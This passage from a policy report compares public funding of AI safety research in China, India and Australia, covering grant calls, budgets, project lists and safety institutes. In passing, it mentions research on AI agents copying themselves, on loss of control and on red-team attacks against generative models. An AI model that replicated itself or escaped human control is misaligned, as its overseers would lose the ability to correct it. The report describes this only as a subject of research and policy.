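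Under the OECD's primary-objective rule, the 2026 round of the foundation's programme on explainable AI belongs in neither the narrow nor the broad count, although understanding why a model behaves as it does could help people to control it. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* set out plans for 20 to 25 projects of 800,000 yuan each and six to eight of 3 million. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* sets out about five projects of 2 million yuan each and four of 3 to 5 million. The 2026 topics include fusion reactor design, aircraft engines and a model that reads pathology slides. One project on why neural networks behave as they do during training might help safety researchers, but the foundation wants it to produce better training methods and a new architecture.

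### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, uses it in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) for AI safety, network security and data security, sometimes in the same sentence. Translators have to choose one English word or use both, as the newsletter ChinAI does by writing "Safety/Security" in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks Chinese safety work, translated a list of official priorities for AI standards. The list includes "agent safety", "AI safety guardrails" and "AI security capability maturity assessment", and the original almost certainly uses *anquan* in all three.

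The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a search for AI and *anquan* in research calls returns projects with very little in common. For example, the guideline for one national cybersecurity project, *国家网络空间安全国家科技重大专项第三批项目申报指南*, calls for computer systems that let the police and the power industry keep working during a large attack by another state, and sets a target of restoring 10 terabytes of data within half an hour. AI could well be part of the solution, but the project has nothing to do with harm from AI systems.

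### The ministries' programmes

The National Key R&D Programme funds larger projects than the foundation and gives researchers less freedom. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees it, but other ministries now run many of its parts. In a December 2025 notice on seven of these parts, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) required each proposal to cover all the research and targets in its topic. Teams had at least 50 days to apply.

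The targets can be very specific. MOST's draft for 2022, *“十四五”国家重点研发计划“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*, included a topic on the security of AI models trained across many computers. The team had to detect more than 98 per cent of attacks on the training process while losing no more than 5 per cent of the model's accuracy. Such targets make it easy to check whether a team has delivered, but they suit alignment badly because there is no agreed measure of whether a very capable model has the goals its developers intended.

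That topic was part of a programme on governing cyberspace, which offered 255 million yuan for 15 tasks in MOST's 2021 guideline and 228 million for 19 tasks in its 2023 guideline. In 2024 the central government's cyberspace office took charge of the call and offered 40 million yuan for eight topics, according to a notice from Hong Kong Baptist University (2024). Only one of the eight topics mentions large AI models, and it concerns data security when training a model for the water industry.

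Grant 2023YFB3106700 probably came from the 2023 call, which covered online harms and content governance. *Chinese research grant 2023YFB3106700* (2026), a discussion on the mailing list of the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, translates the project's title as "Research on Generalized Security Theory for Dark Web Suppression". The subject fits the call, but the discussion doesn't confirm the link. The project belongs in neither count because the dark web isn't an AI system. Outsiders have to piece together details of Key R&D awards because China has no central public register that gives each award's title, leader, dates and amount.

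China also has a separate national project meant to make the country a world leader in AI. NYU Shanghai (2026) announced the project's first call for proposals of 2026 in June. The guideline, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, sets six tasks for up to 43 two-year projects, nearly all on using AI for science. The exception is a task to build a toolkit that finds and repairs made-up facts, false citations and impossible experiments in the output of scientific AI systems. Three teams will receive funding to compete on this task, an arrangement Chinese officials call a horse race. Each toolkit must detect at least 90 per cent of fake references and cut the average rate of hallucinations by at least 15 per cent.

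The toolkit's title includes the word "alignment", which here means agreement with the laws of science. The work is about reliability, so it fits only the broad count. Winners must also bring in at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of state money. A company that sells research software might manage that, but a university group studying how to control future AI systems would probably struggle. The foundation's safety calls don't have this condition.

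### Laboratories backed by Shanghai and Beijing

City governments also support research institutes that hire their own scientists. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important of these for safety. Its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry, but its researchers have also built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that check whether AI models produce toxic content or help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs a national working group on AI safety standards and has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

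Shanghai's science commission also uses the laboratory to shape its grants. In April 2025 the two bodies issued *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), a call for basic research on large models that offers 500,000 yuan each for up to two one-year projects per topic. The first three topics are robots that teach themselves new skills, models that improve through their own experience, and better scientific reasoning. All three are capability research, and models that change themselves after release are arguably among the harder ones to control.

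Beijing backs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops models and has hosted discussions of AI risk, and the smaller Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A new AI safety hub opened in the city in July 2026 (*Nathan Goes to China*, 2026). Laboratories like these generally receive their money as a block and divide it internally, so funding calls don't show how much goes to safety.

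| Call | Projects or topics | State money (yuan) | Length | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2022 | 26–33 projects | 34–44 million | 3–4 years | Explainability, for better AI methods |
| NSFC, generative AI, 2024 | 6 projects | 3 million | 1 year | Alignment and evaluation, one topic each |
| NSFC, data science and AI, late 2024 | 10–15 projects | 35 million | 2 years | 3 of 12 topics |
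| NSFC, explainable AI, 2026 | About 9 projects | 22–30 million | 3 years | No safety topic |
| Key R&D, cyberspace, 2021 | 15 tasks | 255 million | Up to 3 years | Mainly network and data security, plus online content |
| Key R&D, cyberspace, 2023 | 19 tasks | 228 million | Up to 3 years | Same as 2021 |
| Key R&D, cyberspace, 2024 | 8 topics | 40 million | 3 years | One topic on training data |
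| National AI project, 2026 | Up to 43 projects | Not stated | 2 years | 3 projects on hallucination |
| Shanghai, large models, 2025 | Up to 2 per topic | 0.5 million each | 1 year | Listed under capabilities above |
| Fujian province, 2025 | 1 project | 2 million | 18 months | Weaknesses in AI models |

The foundation's figures cover direct costs only, so the state's full cost is somewhat higher. All the amounts are commitments.

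### Four topics and the two counts

Content control is the hardest of the four to place. A detector for AI-made videos fits the broad count, but a system that finds banned posts written by people fits neither count. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so training a chatbot to avoid politically sensitive answers is, strictly speaking, alignment, because it makes the system do what its developer intends. Including all such training would count censorship as safety research. The primary-objective rule helps because the purpose of this training is to control what people read, whereas the purpose of training a chatbot not to explain how to make a weapon is to prevent harm.

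Research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attack, belongs in the broad count when it aims to protect a model. Examples are the 2022 draft on attacks during training and the part of a Fujian network data security project, described in the province's 2025 call for AI projects, that automatically looks for weaknesses in AI models. Attacking a language model to see whether it will give dangerous help is an evaluation, so it belongs in the narrow count. The foundation's 2024 topics include both kinds of work.

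Alignment meets both criteria, and the clearest example is in the generative AI call of January 2024. But the foundation justified that topic partly by the wish to make models more effective and improve their reasoning, so some of the half million yuan may have paid for more capable models.

Loss of control would also fit on both counts, but neither of the foundation's 2024 calls on large models made it a topic. The closest topic was intrinsically safe and controllable models. Its research on abnormal behaviour could help detect a model that resists its operators, but the topic also includes watermarks and copyright protection, which are about ownership.

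On this reading, at most 9.75 million yuan from the two foundation calls falls under the narrow count. This is the 8.75 million estimated above plus the funding for one project each on alignment and evaluation. The 2023 cyberspace call alone was worth about 23 times that total.

### How much frontier safety research China funds

People who believe China funds a substantial amount of AI safety research usually start from what its researchers publish. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Some of the work is well inside the narrow count, such as the papers mentioned in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* on the risk that AI agents copy themselves and on defences against people who retrain a model for harmful purposes.

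The state probably pays for much of this research. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Most Chinese universities are public, so the state probably pays the professors and many of the students. But companies also fund university research, and Concordia's figures don't separate the sources of funding.

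The last premise is that the papers use a substantial amount of public money. Suppose each used 100,000 yuan, which might cover part of a doctoral student's year and some computing. A year of papers at April's rate would then cost about 68 million yuan, seven times the upper estimate for the two foundation calls. The assumed cost per paper could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way, but even at a third of that total, most of the money would come from outside the two calls.

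The three cyberspace calls in the table total 523 million yuan, against 38 million for the two foundation calls with alignment topics. The opposing argument, that China mostly funds content control and network security, starts from this difference. The difference shows that network security is a priority, but not that China neglects AI safety more than other countries do, because any large state spends far more on cybersecurity than on alignment.

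Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese authorities concentrate on information security and content, and that AI companies treat safety largely as a matter of compliance. WAIC is the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) described a state-led safety benchmark aimed at data leaks and hallucinations.

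These attitudes may be changing. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that the head of China's spy agency warned in September 2026 that AI could endanger national security, and that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers. Concordia AI reported the same month that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes policymakers preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. These developments came too late to affect the calls in the table. If officials are serious about these risks, loss of control should begin to appear in guidelines from 2027.

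For now, the sceptics are right about the topics that the state chooses and funds by name. Their opponents are probably right that public money also supports a good deal of frontier safety research through salaries and general grants. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those salaries and grants count as government funding for safety. They do under the OECD's general approach to public research money, but they are weak evidence of government policy, because a professor can move from computer vision to alignment without an official approving the subject.

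Researchers without a university or laboratory post have much less access to state funding. Under NSFC's 2026 application rules, researchers with no host institution of their own may apply for only two types of grant, and only if a registered institution agrees to host them. The special calls on large models excluded them altogether. In an essay quoted by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

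### The China AI Safety and Development Association and the new five-year plan

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives its Chinese name, which means roughly "China AI development and safety research network". It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, each with its own staff and budget.

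According to AI Frontiers, the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own as of October 2025. It therefore counts as zero in a funding total, like South Korea's consortium. It has mainly represented China abroad and gathered safety commitments from companies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation pivotal for the governance of frontier AI in China but also points to substantial obstacles at home. Even without a budget, the association could influence which topics ministries choose, especially if its members help draft the guidelines.

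The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 sets the direction for those ministries. The Communist Party leadership's recommendations for the plan, from October 2025, call for better laws, rules and ethical standards for AI, and for stronger national security capabilities in fields that include AI. They include no funding figure for safety research, which is not unusual because the party's recommendations set aims and ministries fund them later through programmes and calls. In December 2025 MIIT was still issuing calls under the previous plan. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in late 2025 to add state support for AI research and oversight of AI risks, which Concordia AI describes as a sign of policy attention without new legal requirements.

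### Why no reliable total exists

In early 2024 the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reported that, according to Concordia AI, China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. Funding calls since then allow a partial total of commitments, but they don't show how much safety research the state has paid for.

The matching rules make it hard to tell how much of a project's funding is public. If a national AI project gets 2 million yuan from the central government and 8 million from elsewhere, the public contribution could be anything from 2 to 10 million, depending on whether the 8 million comes from a company, a university or a city government. Provinces such as Fujian also run their own funding calls, which a count of national programmes leaves out.

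International comparisons can avoid the difficulty by asking only whether a government has set up dedicated funding for AI safety research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes this among its criteria and sets no minimum amount. On a generous reading, the foundation's three million yuan for generative AI might meet this criterion.

The largest unknown is probably how much AI safety research the foundation funds through its ordinary grants, for which researchers propose their own topics. The foundation was due to fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). If one in a thousand concerned alignment or the evaluation of advanced models, that would be about 70 projects, more than three times the number planned under the two special calls for all topics combined.

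## India: themed project calls within a national AI mission

The Indian government funds AI safety research through a national mission, a large programme for one technology. The cabinet approves a mission, fixes its total budget for several years and divides it into components, each with its own allocation. Officials then call for proposals on chosen themes, much as Chinese agencies do. This gives safety research a public budget line, which South Korea's institute lacks, but India's cabinet set the amount very low at the start.

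### A small pillar in a large mission

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore for five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or US$1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), lists the mission's components, which officials call pillars.

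| Component | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for building large AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission allocates about US$2.3 million to its safety pillar, a fifth of what it sets aside for overheads. According to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, the government is backing a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay with ₹988.6 crore to build AI models, about 48 times the safety pillar's budget.

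The ₹20.46 crore is a commitment. A member of parliament had asked how much of the mission's money each pillar had used, and the minister replied with allocations and a list of activities but no spending figures.

### Two calls and thirteen projects

The first call, MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, predates the mission. It opened in December 2023 under an earlier national AI programme and closed in February 2024. It offered grants for ten projects of up to two years, on ten themes. These included machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data or behaviour), synthetic data, bias, privacy, explanations of AI decisions and tools for auditing algorithms. None of the themes covered dangerous abilities or loss of control.

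Inc42 also reported that the government received 2,000 proposals. MeitY chose eight of them. It can hardly have lacked applicants for the last two grants, so it must have lacked either money or good enough proposals.

The second call opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals. The government named five winners ten months later, in the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

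| Round | Theme | Hosts | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Unlearning in generative models |
| 1 | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data to reduce bias |
| 1 | Bias | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Bias in health care systems |
| 1 | Explainability | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | Explainable, private AI for security |
| 1 | Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Machine learning that protects personal data |
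| 1 | Certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Nishpaksh, a fairness test |
| 1 | Auditing | CivicDataLab | ParakhAI, audits with public participation |
| 1 | Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM, risk assessment for language models |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, detection using several AI agents |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | AI Vishleshak, for fake video, audio and signatures |
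| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of cloned voices |
| 2 | Bias | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Gender bias in language models for farming |
| 2 | Penetration testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, attacks on generative AI to find weaknesses |

TEC, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, is the government's telecoms standards body and a partner in three projects.

Neither list of winners includes award amounts. If MeitY divided the pillar's whole budget equally among the 13 projects, each would get ₹1.57 crore, or about US$175,000. The real average is probably lower, because the budget also covers guidelines and other work.

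Nearly all the projects fit the broad count. Anvil and Track-LLM come closest to the narrow count, since both evaluate language models, and the unlearning project could qualify if its team uses the method to remove dangerous knowledge. At the average above, those three would receive ₹4.7 crore, about US$520,000.

### Nishpaksh, a fairness test

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, Hindi for "impartial", that automates a fairness standard TEC published in 2023. A developer first answers a questionnaire that rates the risk of bias in seven areas, from the training data to human oversight. The developer then picks fairness measures and thresholds to suit the use, since a hospital and a recruiter run different risks. Finally, the tool runs the model on test data and calculates the measures.

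The simplest measure is the statistical parity difference, which compares how often two groups get a favourable result:

$$SPD = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ is a favourable prediction, and $A$ is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the other. If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the difference is 0.2. Other measures compare the model's error rates.

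The tool then combines the measures into a Bias Index, which is the typical distance between the model's results $M_j$ and those of a "fair" baseline model, $M'_j$:

$$BI = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (M_j - M'_j)^2}$$

The overall Fairness Score falls as the Bias Index rises. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), these combined scores are the feature that other open-source fairness tools lack.

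The tool's scores depend on the quality of the baseline model. Prakash and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, a widely used set of American criminal records, comparing a baseline trained for fairness with two models left biased by race or gender. They conclude that the baseline came closest to equal treatment, but their results table contradicts this. The baseline's statistical parity difference is 0.187, against 0.106 for the race-biased model, which also has the smaller gap on the other four measures. The table also gives two related error measures the same value, although one must be at least twice the other under the paper's definitions. Mislabelled columns or a calculation error could explain some of this. Taken at face value, the figures give the race-biased model a Bias Index of about 0.2 because it is more equal than the baseline. A regulator would need to resolve these discrepancies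 before using the score for certification.

Even so, the project has produced working software, which the mission's repository, AIKosh, offers for download. By late 2026 AIKosh had recorded 1,100 views of the software but only four downloads, although developers could also have got the open-source code elsewhere. The tool works on tables of data, according to IIIT Delhi, so a bank could use it to check a loan model but not a chatbot. Prakash and colleagues plan to extend it to text and images.

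### ParakhAI, an audit by the people affected

CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* deals with systems that help decide who gets a benefit, a punishment or an opportunity. It proposes that the people affected take part throughout a system's life: in a public consultation, during development, after release and in later assessments. They would also have a way to report discrimination or exclusion. CivicDataLab wants to adapt the process to people's language, region, digital skills and access to smartphones.

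This could catch failures that Nishpaksh would miss. A family that wrongly loses its food ration knows at once, while a statistical test would find the problem only if the agency's data recorded the family correctly. But people often can't tell that a system treated someone else better, and an agency can ignore their reports. CivicDataLab says participation needs a formal basis in governance and law as well as informal channels, and a research grant can't create the legal basis.

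CivicDataLab has put a platform online, but its project page reports no completed audits. ParakhAI's value depends on whether a public agency lets people audit a system it uses. CivicDataLab also held a roundtable on public participation in AI evaluation, *CivicSabha 2.0*, with Karya, one of the second-round winners.

### A safety institute made of partners

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a coordinating office inside the mission assigns work to universities, companies and other partners. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, says each partner sets up a "cell" of its own people. The institute called for partners in May 2025 and extended the deadline to July. According to fundsforNGOs, the work on offer included safety research and testing, but also legal frameworks, training and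 product development.

The spokes can receive money for their work under IndiaAI's grant rules, which apply to the call. Partners will take up projects under the Safe and Trusted pillar, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Applicants need technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure of their own, so a large IIT is better placed to become a partner than a small civil society group like CivicDataLab.

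The institute has no line of its own in the mission's budget, which the cabinet approved ten months before the institute was announced. Unless MeitY moves money from another pillar, the cells and any future research calls must share the ₹20.46 crore. Still, the institute's partners can get grants for specific work, whereas China's association is a network without a budget.

The Carnegie Endowment (September 2024) noted that the skills to test AI systems were not necessarily available inside the Indian government. The hub-and-spoke model draws on universities for these skills, but the partners keep most of the experience, a problem Japan's institute has with its contractors. IndiaAI describes the institute as established, but twenty months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one. Partners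 and cells may well exist without amounting to an institute that can test a leading model.

### Local harms or advanced models

The strongest argument for putting local harms first is that foreign developers won't look for them. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested 14 popular language models on more than 20,000 scenarios involving caste, religion, region and tribe. The models were biased against marginalised groups and repeated common stereotypes. Toolkits built around American ideas of race would miss most of these biases.

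Differences in advice are harder to interpret. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) compares AI-generated financial advice for men and women. In the comparison that also varied the person's district, about 49 per cent of the advice for women mentioned government schemes, compared with 37 per cent for men. The gap could reflect a stereotype that women need welfare, or it could be sensible if more schemes are open to women.

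A second argument is based on India's position in the industry. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) cites analysts who consider wider adoption and its consequences a more immediate concern for a country that is not at the frontier. Aneja's *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that India should aim to make AI useful to people instead of racing to build the most advanced model. Aneja has a stake in the question because she heads Digital Futures Lab, which has one of the second-round projects.

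The argument is a better case for the priority than for what the pillar has done so far. None of the 13 project titles mentions an Indian language. Nishpaksh's published test used American data, although MeitY wanted tools based on Indian datasets. *FairI Tales* acknowledges funding from Indian and American philanthropies and does not mention the mission.

Critics think the government is neglecting advanced models. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) praises India's guidelines but says the country still needs full-time experts to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently, as well as mandatory incident reports. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026) complains that a September summit in New Delhi discussed access to AI while the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. MK wants India to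 press for independent evaluators inside those companies, though India could hardly supply any without paying to train them.

The critics are right that being behind the frontier is a poor reason for India to ignore it. Indian banks and hospitals can use foreign models, and AI agents run from abroad could attack Indian computer systems. The mission is also paying for large Indian models, including one reported to have a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

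But the two priorities needn't compete. Testing whether a chatbot still refuses to explain how to make a weapon when asked in Tamil or Bhojpuri is research on local languages and also belongs in the narrow count. Indian universities are well placed to do this work. A second safety pillar of the same size, reserved for such tests, would cost another 0.2 per cent of the mission's budget.

### Since the AI Impact Summit

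India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but the new work around it was mostly about using AI. A guide for developers of voice technology in Indian languages came out on 20 February, according to Vikaspedia's *Indic voice technologies for an inclusive digital India*. Digital Futures Lab helped write it, with support from an Indian government language programme and a German-funded development project. The guide promotes inclusive and responsible products, but it is practical guidance, so it is left out of both counts.

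By July 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million hours of processor time for 237 projects, according to Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), which summarises a government release. At an assumed ₹100 an hour, this time is worth ₹93 crore, more than four times the safety pillar's budget. The first-round safety teams had to use their own institutions' computers. One per cent of the processor time, worth nearly ₹1 crore, would substantially help a team testing language models.

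MeitY continues to issue themed calls outside safety. In December 2026 it offered pilot grants of up to ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees) per team for AI in cancer care, according to Webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions* (2026). At ₹50 lakh each, the 13 safety projects would have used ₹6.5 crore, leaving about ₹14 crore for a third round. At three times that amount, they would have used nearly all of the pillar's budget with more than two years of the mission left.

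## Australia and other governments: institutes with little or no grant money

India's safety institute gives its work to universities and companies, while Australia's is a branch of a government department where civil servants do the work. In-house institutes like Australia's spend nearly all their money on staff and computing, so researchers outside government receive little or none.

### A small but permanent budget

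Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Ayres (2025) said it was meant to help the government assess the risks of AI as the technology changes. When an interviewer asked how much the institute would cost and how many people would work there, he gave neither figure and said the funding would come through the usual budget process.

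The amount appeared weeks later in the Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, an update to the annual budget. The government committed A$29.8 million over four years, starting with A$3.6 million in the financial year that ended in June 2026. The institute then gets A$10.5 million, A$7.8 million and A$8.0 million, and from 2029–30 it gets A$7.9 million a year with no end date. (The rounded yearly figures add up to A$29.9 million, which some news reports use.)

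Australia's ongoing funding is an advantage because it lets the industry department offer permanent jobs. Japan's institute received a much larger sum, but as a one-off supplement that it could not safely spend on such jobs.

### Four teams and no powers

The plan for the institute is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings that the department released under freedom of information law. The institute has four teams:

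- one tracks new AI capabilities, risks and harms;
- one tests advanced AI systems and does research on their safety;
- one advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies;
- one handles requests from the rest of government and checks whether regulators act on the risks they are told about.

The institute has no statutory powers and does not advise the public. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for companies.

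Only the testing team's work clearly belongs in the narrow count. If the department divided the budget equally among the four teams, the testing team would get about A$7.5 million over four years, or A$1.9 million a year. Its real share could be higher, since testing requires computing power and the other three teams mostly need office space. The budget's increase to A$10.5 million in 2026–27 may reflect the cost of setting up test systems, although the budget update does not explain it.

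The budget also limits how many people the institute can employ. A$7.9 million a year would pay for about 30 people at an assumed A$250,000 each, including overheads, if the institute bought nothing else. The department planned to have in-house testing of the most advanced models running by 30 April 2026, but it was still recruiting when senators questioned Ayres in the first half of the year. By then the government had appointed a general manager, Kate Conroy, who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI.

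Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three research interests: how advanced systems behave in complex settings or alongside other AI agents, how risks change as those systems interact with people and organisations, and how to measure emerging risks better. The first and third clearly fall within the narrow count. Australia has also contributed to several joint tests run by the international network of institutes, including one on whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud.

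### Whether outside researchers get anything

The budget update does not set aside any of the A$29.8 million for grants and describes the purpose as building "capability within government". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' table for the Senate, *2025-26 MYEFO Measures*, splits several other programmes into components but lists the institute as a single item.

The institute says it conducts, supports and takes part in research, and "supports" could include a contract with a university. It also draws on the national science agency, CSIRO, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The only payment to outsiders it mentions is its sponsorship of the Australian AI Safety Forum, a conference. On this evidence, this report counts the institute's grant funding as zero, though Australia has separately pledged money for international research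 on synthetic content.

The government does offer grants for other AI work, and the amounts are larger.

| Item | Commitment | Period | Main recipients | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | A$29.8 million | Four years from 2025–26 | Its own staff and systems | Narrow, in part |
| AI Accelerator grants | Up to A$70 million | Rounds in 2026 and 2027 | Companies working with researchers | Neither |
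| AI plan for the public service | A$225.2 million | Four years from 2025–26 | Government agencies | Neither |
| Extra funding for CSIRO | A$233.0 million | Two years from 2025–26 | CSIRO | Safety share unknown |

The Accelerator grants are the closest thing to a funding call that safety researchers could enter. They go through the Cooperative Research Centres programme, so applicants need a consortium of industry and research partners, according to the Australian Information Industry Association's *Federal Budget Analysis 2026/27* (2026). When Ayres launched the National AI Plan, he said the grants were meant to help local businesses and researchers turn their ideas into products. The OECD's primary-objective rule therefore excludes the whole programme from both counts. A company could still use a grant to build a deepfake detector, but Singapore's experience with a similar company requirement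 suggests that few consortia would propose alignment work.

It is harder to measure how much general research money goes to AI safety. CSIRO was due to receive about A$1.12 billion in 2026–27, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026). If 0.1% of that went to AI safety, it would be A$1.1 million, more than half of what the testing team would get in an average year under an equal split. The Australian Research Council, which funds university research, also pays for work on the social effects of AI.

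There are good reasons to keep a small budget in-house. The institute advises ministers and works with intelligence agencies, so it handles information that a university team might not be allowed to see. Its staff must also follow public service rules on security and conflicts of interest. And A$7.5 million a year is not much to split between staff and grants.

The institute does nothing to train the people it needs. Australia relied on outside researchers for its part in the joint tests, and it would need more of them to replace staff who leave. Spending A$1 million a year on grants, about an eighth of the budget, would fund roughly ten awards the size of CIFAR's first Catalyst grants. That seems worth the cost, though an institute that is still hiring could reasonably wait a year or two before inviting applications.

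### How the budget compares

At the Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia's institute would get so much less than its counterparts. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* compares the Australian institute's A$29.9 million over four years with A$120 million a year for the British institute and 50 million over five years for the Canadian one.

The comparison with Britain is fair, and the gap is about sixteenfold. The comparison with Canada is misleading because more than half of the Canadian money goes to CIFAR for outside research. The rest comes to C$4.6 million a year, compared with an average of A$7.5 million for Australia, and the two dollars are worth roughly the same. On the original budgets, Australia planned to spend more inside government than Canada, and most of the difference between the two totals is grant money. Canada's second C$50 million, promised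 in June 2026, could change this.

Ayres told the senators that the institute had received "substantial investment" and that its design was much like that of the British and Canadian institutes. All three sit inside government departments, but the British and Canadian institutes also fund outside research, while the Australian one does not.

*Red warning light*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, also discusses whether the budget is enough. It puts the budget of Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year. That is close to S$10 million, a fifth of the Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant, so the figure presumably includes the centre's research on privacy and digital identity. If only work in the narrow count is included, Singapore's lead over Australia could easily disappear.

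### Kate Chaney's A$100 million

On 1 May 2026, eleven days before the federal budget, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) for raising the institute's funding to as much as A$100 million a year, about 13 times the planned average.

Much of the case rests on access to new models. The British institute had been able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model that Chaney considered a major threat to companies' cybersecurity, but Australia had not. Chaney attributed this to the British institute's larger budget. Money surely helps, since a developer gains little from giving a model to people who can't test it properly. But the British institute had also had two more years to build relationships with developers, which a bigger budget would not immediately make up for. By May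 the Australian government had signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft, which may bring some access at little cost.

Chaney's economic argument is weaker. The article cites an estimate that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but that figure covers all of AI, and very little of it can depend on the size of one institute. Chaney's claim that AI testing and certification businesses will gather in countries with respected public institutions is more plausible, but the article gives no example.

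The best argument in Pearls and Irritations is that officials who lack technical advice may restrict AI more than they need to, because they can't tell which systems are dangerous. This is a reason to fund expertise even if the risks of AI are exaggerated, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of economic growth.

The article doesn't mention grants. The money was for experts, testing and work with developers, so the institute would have spent most of it in-house. A tenth of the A$100 million a year would have given outside teams A$10 million, about four times what CIFAR awarded in 2025. The institute would probably have struggled to spend the rest quickly. Japan's institute had ¥8.8 billion but only 31 staff, and Australia's was starting with fewer. A rise over several years would have been easier to defend than a jump to A$100 million.

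### The May 2026 budget

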